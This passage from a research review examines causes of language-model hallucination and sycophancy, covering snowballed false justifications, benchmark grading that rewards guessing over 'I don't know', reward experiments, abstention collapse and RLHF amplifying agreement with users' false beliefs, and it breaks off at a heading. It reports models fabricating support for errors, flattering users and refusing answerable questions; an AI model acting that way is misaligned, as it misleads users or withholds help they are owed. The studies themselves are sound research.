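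Another model wrote the wrong steps, and the researchers used only problems that the tested models could solve. A model may be worse at detecting mistakes caused by its own lack of knowledge.

A mistake can also stay in the reasoning without affecting the answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into solutions to school math problems. Models from the R1 family got the right answer without correcting the error in their written reasoning in 55–78% of cases, and corrected it there in fewer than 6%. Qwen3 4B explicitly backtracked and recovered in 42.7% of cases, and in 81.9% on a harder set of problems.

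Other models recover much less well. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, fixed fewer than 40% of their reasoning errors even when told where the error was. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a study in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on artificial mistakes did not teach models to correct themselves, even when those mistakes covered a wide range of plausible ones. All these models decode from left to right, so the differences between them must come from something else, such as their size or training.

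### Snowballing

A model that doesn't recover from a mistake may invent support for it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It wrongly answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, although the product is 9685. But when asked in a separate question whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 said that it isn't. Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballed hallucination" for a claim that a model makes to support an earlier mistake but rejects when asked about it alone.

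They wrote 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds:

- whether a number is prime
- whether a US senator ever represented a given state and attended a given college
- whether a list of flights connects two cities

GPT-4 began its answers with "Yes" or "No" 95.7% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.4%. GPT-4 got only 16.6% of the questions right, and ChatGPT 39.9%. When asked in a new session about the false claims from their own explanations, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its claims and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

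The low accuracy is weak evidence of how often these models err in ordinary use. All the numbers were prime, and the correct answer to every question about senators or flights was no, so a model that habitually gave the opposite answer would do very badly. The rejection rates have a similar weakness, because the claims were false and a general tendency to answer "no" would also raise them.

Asking the models to think step by step eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. This delays the commitment to an answer, but it also gives the model more computation before it answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that a transformer can't reliably test a large number for primality while producing a single token. On that account, the first error comes from answering too soon, and the model then generates a justification to fit it.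 About 95% of the step-by-step answers that were still wrong contained snowballed claims. Sampling at a higher temperature didn't help.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested for snowballing in longer answers from Qwen3 models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the risk that a claim was false was 29% after a true claim and 1.71 times as high, or about 50%, after a false one. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the risk was already 74% after a true claim and only 1.08 times as high after a false one.

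False claims might cluster because some topics are harder. Chakrabarti partly ruled this out by looking only at answers that contained both true and false claims. But neighboring claims often concern the same detail, so one part of an answer could still be harder than another.

Chakrabarti's further claim that bigger models are less reliable is misleading. On one benchmark, the largest Qwen3 model's answers got worse faster than the smallest model's but remained much more accurate throughout. The largest model's estimated error rate rose from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end, while the smallest model's rose from 63% to about 72%.

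Chakrabarti provides better evidence that the choice of tokens matters, by changing how likely a model was to choose certain tokens. At each step, a stronger model also computed its own probabilities. When the two models disagreed strongly, the method reduced the chance of tokens on which their disagreement was unusually large or small, while keeping the average disagreement the same. The best settings cut later false claims by 35–74% in six models. However, some of the improvement could come from the stronger model's knowledge, because the method used its probabilities to decide which tokens to avoid.

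Models may not often repeat a false statement later in a conversation. *HalluHard* (2026) counted 299 incorrect references in GPT-5's first replies, and GPT-5 repeated 16 of them (5%) in later turns. This count would not include new errors that build on an old one.

### Replacing the first wrong fact

If an early error causes later ones, correcting it should reduce them. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) tested this with 200 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short, often obscure factual questions. One asks who developed Japan's first arc lamp. The answer is Ichisuke Fujioka, but GPT-OSS-120B named a different engineer, then added an employer and a city where he had supposedly demonstrated the lamp.

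Three instruction-tuned models gave 600 answers in total. Sadi and colleagues selected the 128 that stated a wrong fact and then built on it, and dropped 17 in which the model had hedged or refused. ALLaM-2-7B, the smallest of the three, gave 72 of the remaining 111 answers. GPT-OSS-120B gave 18, and Qwen3.6-27B gave the other 21. The researchers cut each answer off at the first wrong fact and had the model continue after one of two replacements:

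- the correct fact, such as "Ichisuke Fujioka"
- a different wrong fact, such as "Shoichi Tanaka"

They also asked each question again without any earlier answer. Two annotators scored the results without knowing which version they were reading.

With the correct fact, the share of answers with later errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, excluding five refusals. The average number of false or unsupported claims after the replaced fact fell from 1.70 to 0.75. The continuations were about as long as before, so the models didn't avoid errors by writing less. The share of answers with later errors fell in all three models, though the drop in GPT-OSS-120B could be due to chance.

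But a different wrong fact worked about as well. In the 97 cases where the model refused neither version, 45.4% of answers had later errors after the correct fact and 39.2% after the new wrong one, a difference well within chance. When the models answered the question from scratch, they were right in only 2 of the 111 cases, so the correct fact hadn't let them state information they already had.

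Sadi and colleagues offer two explanations. Any replacement may interrupt the chain of claims that the original fact supported, or the model may have invented some of the later claims separately and happened not to repeat them. The second explanation is made more plausible by their choice of answers in which the model had gone on to build on its mistake, since a fresh continuation would probably contain fewer errors on average whatever they changed. Rewording the original wrong fact without changing its meaning would have been a useful control. If that also halved the errors, the reduction would not depend on changing the fact.

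The experiment doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' account, because it used a different kind of question. The models almost never knew the answers to these obscure questions, so an early mistake could rarely have kept them from giving an answer they knew. To test knowledge, Sadi and colleagues also asked for the correct answer, while Zhang and colleagues asked models to check a false claim, which can be easier. A model might reject Shoichi Tanaka without being able to name Ichisuke Fujioka. Sadi and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with questions that each model can answer correctly on its own.

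The two teams also didn't let a model replace tokens it had already written, so they didn't measure how many hallucinations left-to-right decoding causes. Some methods allow such replacements. For example, *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a model revisit and replace tokens in a window of recent text. Comparing hallucination rates with and without these revisions would be a more direct test.

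### Removing attention

To test the claim about attention, Sadi and colleagues compared five pairs of existing models, each with one Pythia model and one Mamba model. Pythia models use attention, while Mamba models carry information forward in a fixed-size state that they update with every token. Both families learned from the same text, with the same tokenizer. The two models in each pair are about the same size, and the pairs range from roughly 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

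The test used 111 facts, such as national capitals, chemical symbols and the writers of famous books. Each conflict item hid a false version of one fact, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", among true but unrelated statements. The text had 9 or 31 lines, and the false statement came at the beginning, middle or end, which made six items per fact and 666 in total. An earlier pilot with fewer facts and only nine-line texts was too easy to show a difference between the two largest models, which both repeated the falsehood every time.

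At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the falsehood on 650 items and Mamba on 566. Four other models with attention repeated it on at least 98.8% of the items with longer texts.

Mamba might have repeated fewer falsehoods because it had learned more of the facts, so Sadi and colleagues reran the comparison using only facts that both models in a pair had given correctly without a text. Mamba might also have failed to pick up information from the planted line. To check this, they planted true statements of facts that the model hadn't learned, so that it could get the answer only from the text. The table shows the results of both controls, which used the longer texts.

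| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Falsehoods repeated, of 666 | Repeated when both knew the fact | Unknown facts Mamba read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 646 / 427 | 80 / 28 of 87 | 43 of 57 |
| 1B / 790M | 653 / 542 | 73 / 40 of 78 | 14 of 14 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 / 186 | 235 / 63 of 243 | 4 of 6 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 / 566 | 264 / 210 of 279 | 7 of 8 |

The smallest pair is missing because both models often failed to use the planted line. When that line was true, Pythia 160M gave the right answer for only 25 of 106 unknown facts and Mamba 130M for 41 of 96. A model that misses true statements may also miss false ones, so its failure to repeat a falsehood doesn't show whether it resisted the falsehood.

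The difference remained in all four larger pairs when both models had learned the fact, so differences in what they had learned don't explain it. The reading control is less conclusive, especially for the 1.4-billion-parameter pair, which had by far the largest difference, because it included only six facts that Mamba hadn't learned, and Mamba read four of them correctly. Mamba also repeated the falsehood less often in longer texts and when the falsehood came in the middle, as we would expect if Mamba sometimes failed to retain it. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that Mamba may read a statement less reliably when it conflicts with something the model has learned.

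The repeated falsehoods also may not count as hallucinations. The prompt told the models to answer using only the text, and the question began "According to the text". "Sydney" was therefore the answer the prompt asked for, and Mamba's "Canberra" ignored the instruction. The experiment shows that the Pythia models followed the text more closely, which is a fault when the text is wrong but useful when it is right. In a system that looks up documents before answering, a false document can therefore mislead the model even about facts it knows.

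The comparison doesn't isolate attention either, because Pythia and Mamba also differ in other parts of their layers and in their training settings. Mamba's rate ranged from 28% of items at 1.4 billion parameters to 85% at 2.8 billion, so something besides the absence of attention must affect it. The test also used only base models with no more than about 3 billion parameters, and post-training could make a model more or less likely to accept a false statement in its input.

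The models with and without attention were equally bad at recalling obscure facts. When Sadi and colleagues gave the 2.8-billion-parameter pair 200 SimpleQA questions without any accompanying text, each model answered 3 correctly. On 182 of the questions, both models gave a false answer. Sadi and colleagues conclude that removing attention does not change this kind of failure, although scores so close to zero left little room for a difference.

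The paper's data suggest that Mamba and Pythia models do differ in how well they recall easier facts. Without a text, the Mamba model in every pair recalled more of the 111 facts than the Pythia model. The scores were 103 to 95 in the largest pair and 97 to 27 for Mamba 790M and Pythia 1B. For failures on obscure facts, a more likely explanation is something both families share, such as their training data or the next-token loss.

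## Do training statistics and all-or-nothing grading cause hallucination?

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining causes hallucinations and that grading makes them persist. This could explain why models fail on obscure facts whether or not they use attention. Both parts of the argument include a mathematical proof, but how much the proofs explain about real chatbots depends on their assumptions and on a few recent experiments.

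### Why learning from true text can produce false statements

Writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognizing one. Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into an inequality. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*, and imagine a test in which half the examples are training texts and half are random errors. A language model can take this test if we count a text as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

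$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of test examples it misjudges ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is.

Suppose a model has learned that birthdays are dates but has no information about Kalai's birthday, which the training text always states correctly. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid, including the right one. It therefore misclassifies the valid half of the test, and err<sub>iiv</sub> is 0.5. There are 364 errors and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". With δ at zero, the error rate must be at least 1 − 2/364, or 0.995. The model's actual error rate is 364/365,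 or 0.997.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the inequality allows for this through δ. δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it classifies as valid and those texts' share of the training text. The model that always abstains gives "I don't know" a probability of 1, but in this example the training text never contains that response. So δ is 1, and the lower bound falls below zero.

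Pretraining pushes δ toward zero because, when δ is large, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss. A base model therefore learns to state dates about as often as its training text does, whether or not it has learned the right ones. Post-training can undo this calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

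The proof applies to any model that fits the distribution of its training text, including models that aren't transformers or don't predict one token at a time. In this account, hallucination results from fitting that distribution rather than from left-to-right prediction in particular.

### Facts that appear only once

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues proved a bound based on the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays you have read about so far came up only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next one will be new to you. With *N* training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

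$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The second term contains the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 18% for a perfectly calibrated model. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, so the bound is negative and therefore useless. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much improved for large *N*.

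The theorem assumes that correct answers are random and unrelated to one another, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues concede that this last assumption is unrealistic. They expect real conditions, including errors in the training data, to make hallucination more common, but they have not proved this.

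Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the predicted relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. Invented references don't fit the prediction as well. Books and papers tend to be mentioned in many places, such as publication lists and other people's bibliographies, so few should appear only once in the training text, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks simply store titles less reliably than databases do. They also list other sources of error: falsehoods copied from the training text, unfamiliar kinds of prompt and problems that are too hard to compute.

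### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers go further and argue that hallucination is unavoidable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, number all possible models and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to each question as something other than the output of the model with the same number. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one question.

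This proof counts any output that differs from the defined answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know". It therefore shows that no model can answer every conceivable question correctly, but not that a model must give false answers. Kalai and colleagues agree that accuracy will never reach 100%, but they conclude that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain. Their example is a program that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The disagreement is mostly about what to call a hallucination. Mohsin and colleagues also name all-or-nothing grading as one source of hallucination.

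### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has any chance of being right, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues would instead state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

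$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, though its formula gives 3.) Abstaining scores zero in both columns of this table:

| Chance of being right | Expected score, ordinary grading | Expected score, wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.2 | −2.2 |
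| 60% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.6 |

An answer that is 60% likely to be right is worth giving under ordinary grading but not under the penalty.

Error penalties are an old idea. C. K. Chow analyzed the tradeoff between errors and abstentions in 1970, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) traces a reward for abstaining in question answering to a 2019 paper. Kalai and colleagues add the proposal to tell the model the penalty, and to do so in mainstream benchmarks instead of special hallucination tests. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might still score it below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

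The calculation proves which response maximizes the score, but not that such scoring causes models to hallucinate. That inference assumes that developers choose training data, methods and finished models largely by benchmark results, and that these choices train models to guess.

### What released models can tell us

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each wrong answer loses one point, GPT-5-mini scores higher, with −4.8 points per 100 questions to o4-mini's −56.2.

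The scoring rule can therefore reverse a ranking, but this comparison doesn't test whether scoring caused the difference in behavior, because the two models also differ in their data, training and design. Changing the instructions for a single model is more informative. When told in the question that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its error rate rose to 76.7% and its accuracy to 21.8%, so its earlier low error rate came from abstaining rather than from knowing more.

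Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but it lowered every model's score under ordinary grading, in GPT-5's case from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a one-point penalty for errors, the method raised every score, GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28.

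Stating the penalty in the question also helped without this method, raising GPT-5's score under the one-point penalty from 0.05 to 0.18. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models still answered too often and scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

### Changing the reward during training

To test the grading rule itself, researchers need to train the same model under different rules. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closest in *TruthRL*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B under each of two rewards. Both rewards gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but one gave −1 for abstaining and the other gave 0. The table shows average results on four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without access to documents.

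| Model | Reward for abstaining | Wrong | Right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Before this training | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1 | 70.6% | 28.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 12.9% | 18.6% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before this training | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1 | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 20.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% |

Scoring abstentions as errors nearly eliminated them and increased false answers by about 10 percentage points in both models. Scoring them as neutral cut false answers by more than half, but it also reduced correct answers somewhat, especially in Qwen. The models still abstained selectively. When the neutral-reward version of Qwen answered, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 29% for the version whose abstentions were scored as errors.

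Wei and colleagues also checked how the reward has this effect. Their training method samples several responses to each question and favors those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the −1 reward gives them all the same score, but the neutral reward favors abstaining. Under the neutral reward, abstentions became more common in such groups and less common in groups that included a correct answer.

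The experiment is good evidence that the reward used in training can amplify hallucination. The reward didn't create the problem in these models, which already gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions. The experiment also doesn't test whether public benchmarks influence developers' decisions and, through them, a model's behavior.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) found a similar effect with a more generous reward, which gave full credit for either a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty. Qwen3 8B learned to abstain on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. A model that always abstained would have earned a perfect reward, so the reward alone can't explain why Qwen kept answering. The paper's explanation is that abstaining only when uncertain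 is the smallest change in behavior that earns a high reward.

### Models that learn to refuse everything

*KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1, the same values that worked for Wei and colleagues, can make a model abstain too much early in training. When every response in a group is an abstention, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing from that group.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer a mathematical account of such collapses. Suppose the model answers a question with probability *p*, which a number *v* controls. Training changes *v* in proportion to

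$$p(1-p)\,\bigl[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\bigr]$$

where *m* is the expected score for answering. The term with β is the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model, whose value was *v*<sub>0</sub>. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) multiplies both terms, and it shrinks from 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 to 0.01 when *p* is 0.01. As the model stops answering, the force that should pull it back fades too.

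If the model made a separate decision for each question, it would still learn to answer those it can solve. Collapse requires the questions to share part of the mechanism for deciding whether to answer, so that many hard questions can also stop the model from answering a few easy ones. During the collapse, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

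Che and colleagues also found that a common way of scaling rewards can erase the intended penalty. In a group with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's scaled score is −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 point or 4.5. The 4.5-point penalty should make a model answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right, but in groups like this the effective threshold is 50%.

In their experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped within ten training steps answering questions it could still solve. A 7-billion-parameter model later began answering again, but they trained it only once. The proofs cover simplified models that separate the decision to answer from the content of the answer, which an ordinary transformer doesn't do. Wei and colleagues' models didn't collapse, even though answering everything would also have lost points on average on their test questions.

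Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- Che and colleagues train the model to give a confidence estimate with every answer, and a program withholds the answer if the estimate is too low.
- *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) pays less for refusing questions that the model can usually answer, and adjusts the payment during training to prevent collapse.
- *TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and colleagues in which the user states a threshold *t* and abstaining earns 2*t* − 1. With a threshold of 75%, abstaining earns 0.5, more than the 0.2 expected from an answer that is 60% likely to be right.

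All-or-nothing grading is therefore only part of the problem. The training method and how the model represents its uncertainty also affect whether a better grading rule makes the model usefully cautious or makes it refuse to answer across the board.

### Parts of the network that favor answering

Rewards don't explain what inside a finished model determines whether it answers. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts responsible for this in ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their questions came from three benchmarks, and many had no answer or lacked the necessary information.

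They defined a margin for the first token of the response:

$$\Delta = \text{score of best answering token} - \text{score of best abstaining token}$$

An abstaining token is one that begins a phrase such as "I don't know". If the margin is zero or more, the model is predicted to answer. This prediction matched what the model did 97.6% of the time. Margins were usually lower for unanswerable questions, but the models still favored answering 27% of them.

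To find the circuit, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward block. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while separate pressures pushed all gates open or shut. They labeled parts that stayed open under pressure to close "commitment-promoting", and parts that stayed closed under pressure to open "abstention-promoting". Together these made up a median of 5.2% of each network. The commitment-promoting parts tended to be in earlier layers, and the researchers conclude that the abstention signal often arrives too late and is too weak to reverse the model's commitment to answering.

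Removing the commitment parts lowered the probability that an answerable question has a higher margin than an unanswerable one (chance is 0.5). The average drop was 0.17, compared with an average of 0.07 across 20 random removals of the same size. In one model the probability fell from 0.73 to 0.40. These parts therefore matter for distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions.

But removing the "commitment-promoting" parts made the models answer more, switching 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The way parts are labeled may explain this, since the label depends on how a part's contribution differs between the two kinds of question. A part that lowers the margin by 1 on answerable questions and by 4 on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting, although it discourages answering in both cases. Removing it would make the model answer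 more unanswerable questions.

Moderately strengthening the abstention parts reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they refused from 32.0% to 41.5%.

A small separate network that used the circuit's activations to decide whether to answer was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone and about 69% for a similar network that used random parts of the models. The models thus contain information about answerability that they don't fully use. However, the study covers only unanswerable questions, not false answers to answerable ones, and it doesn't show how training produced the circuit.

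### When the model has the facts

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has learned the facts it needs. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used 2,925 questions that each described a scientist and asked models to choose between two similar people. The description fitted both people except for one decisive fact. A simple example describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and gives the choice of Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. A model may choose Einstein, despite the "not", because he is strongly associated with relativity.

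The researchers asked about the decisive facts separately, with one question for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, answered both questions correctly for 76.3% of the descriptions, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19.0% of those cases. These wrong choices made up 60.7% of all its errors. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, 36% to 80% of errors occurred on descriptions for which the model answered both questions correctly.

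Missing knowledge still mattered. Claude's error rate was 39.7% when it got at least one of the separate questions wrong. Supplying both scientists' profiles cut the error rate from 37.2% to 3.4% in the worst case and to zero in six of the eight settings. More reasoning reduced Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but Gemini's rose from 2.5% to 3.2%.

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that are more frequent in the training text. They prove that the more frequent association wins if the prompt doesn't change how the model ranks two candidates by plausibility. That premise comes close to assuming that the model ignores the decisive fact, so the theorem explains little about why the model ignores it. They also provide a looser version in which the prompt has limited influence.

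The evidence for frequency is weak too. Hu and colleagues couldn't measure how often each association appeared in the training data, so they estimated each scientist's fame from Wikipedia page views, page length and links. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. They conclude that the shortcut must be an association with a particular award, job or field, rather than fame in general. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it directly.

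They found similar errors in 500 everyday questions where the prompt contained the decisive fact. One question that inspired this set asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Since the models had to choose one of two options, these experiments don't test whether they would abstain if allowed to.

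### Which explanations compete?

Rare facts and frequent associations are competing explanations for a particular wrong answer. Missing knowledge is the better explanation if the model can't give the fact when asked for it alone. Otherwise, something must have gone wrong in using the fact. Claude's results show that both kinds of error can occur in the same model.

Missing knowledge and grading work together to cause hallucination. A model needs to guess only when it hasn't learned a fact, and even then it could abstain. Wei and colleagues also tested models that could consult retrieved documents, so their data let us estimate how missing knowledge and grading interact. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

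| Model | Reward for abstaining | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1 | 70.6% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 12.9% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1 | 63.3% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 20.5% | 18.8% |

Retrieved documents reduced errors by 16 to 21 percentage points when the reward punished abstention. Under the neutral reward, which didn't punish it, they made little difference to errors but raised accuracy, from 18.6% to 37.6% in Qwen. The neutral reward reduced errors by more than the documents did, though retrieved documents can be irrelevant or wrong and so only partly fill the gaps in a model's knowledge.

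The commit-abstain circuit is compatible with the grading explanation, because it concerns how a trained model makes a decision that its rewards may have shaped. Snowballing happens later, when a model builds on a false answer it has already given. Researchers could test whether the reward works through the circuit by looking for the circuit in both versions of Wei and colleagues' models. If it does, the parts of the circuit that promote abstaining should be stronger, or act earlier, in the version that wasn't punished for abstaining.

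## Does the RLHF reward cause sycophancy?

A reward that penalizes "I don't know" can amplify hallucination, and many researchers think the RLHF reward causes sycophancy in a similar way. The evidence supports part of that explanation. Optimizing for a reward that favors agreement makes a model agree more. But base models already tend to give the answer a prompt recommends, and some models begin to abandon correct answers during SFT, before any preference optimization.

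### Raters who prefer agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues gave the standard account in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Raters tend to prefer responses that agree with the user, a reward model learns this from their judgments, and optimization then makes the language model agree more. In the human preference data they examined, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response raters chose. Both raters and reward models sometimes rated a convincing sycophantic response above a correct one.

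Raters also value accuracy, so a taste for agreement doesn't guarantee that RLHF will increase sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. In the RLHF objective given earlier, β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training solves that objective exactly, the new model is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

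where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward.

Suppose that a prompt implies a false belief and that the starting model endorses it with probability *p*. After training, the probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here *m*<sub>1</sub> is the average of *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> over the starting model's agreeing responses, and *m*<sub>0</sub> is the same average over its other responses. Training increases agreement if *m*<sub>1</sub> is larger than *m*<sub>0</sub>. For example, if agreeing responses earn a reward of 1, corrections earn 0 and the starting model agrees 20% of the time, training raises agreement to 40% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 0.5.

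If *p* is zero, it stays at zero, so on this account optimization can amplify sycophancy but can't create it. A model that agreed once in 1,000 times would still agree less than 1% of the time after training with these rewards and β at 0.5.

Weak optimization increases agreement if agreeing responses have the higher average reward. Stronger optimization gives more weight to rare responses with very high rewards, so it can reduce agreement instead. For example, if one correction in ten earns a reward of 5 and the others still earn 0, corrections average 0.5, less than the 1 that agreement earns. Weak optimization (β = 10) then raises agreement slightly, from 20% to 20.6%, but stronger optimization (β = 1) lowers it to 4%.

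Shapira and colleagues then traced the reward back to the raters. If the reward model fits the raters' preferences exactly, the difference in average reward equals

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{raters prefer the agreeing response})}{P(\text{raters prefer the correction})}\right]$$

averaged over pairs that contain one response of each kind. Even if raters choose agreement more often than not, *B* can be negative. If they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, agreement wins 54% of comparisons and *B* is −0.09. The learned reward then favors correction on average, because the tenth pair is so lopsided.

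These proofs assume unlimited preference data and exact optimization. A real reward model fits the raters imperfectly, so *B* guarantees a reward for agreement only if it exceeds the fitting error. The researchers also conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when raters judge responses to their own prompts, because the raters may share the mistaken belief in the prompt.

### Do real reward models favor agreement?

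Shapira and colleagues scored responses with three public reward models trained on human judgments. The prompts either included a user's guess, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or challenged an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate.

Corrective responses had the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30–40%, which is often enough to cause problems. Some of the difference may come from style, since a model told to support the user may also write more warmly or confidently. The prompts also included questions without a factual answer, such as one about the model's favorite color.

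The next test used best-of-*N* selection, in which a language model writes *N* responses and a reward model picks the best. As *N* increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. This result fits the theory, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the same reward model sorted the prompts into groups and picked the responses. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from. This is more direct evidence, but it comes from only one pair of models.

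A less controlled example comes from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that post-training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. The episode works as a natural experiment because sycophancy increased after the update and OpenAI then restored the earlier version. But the rollback reversed every change in the update at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward. That would require training two versions that differed only in the weight given to short-term preference signals. The update also increased sycophancy in a model that had already been through post-training, so the episode provides little evidence about where sycophancy originates.

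### Conflicting results from base models

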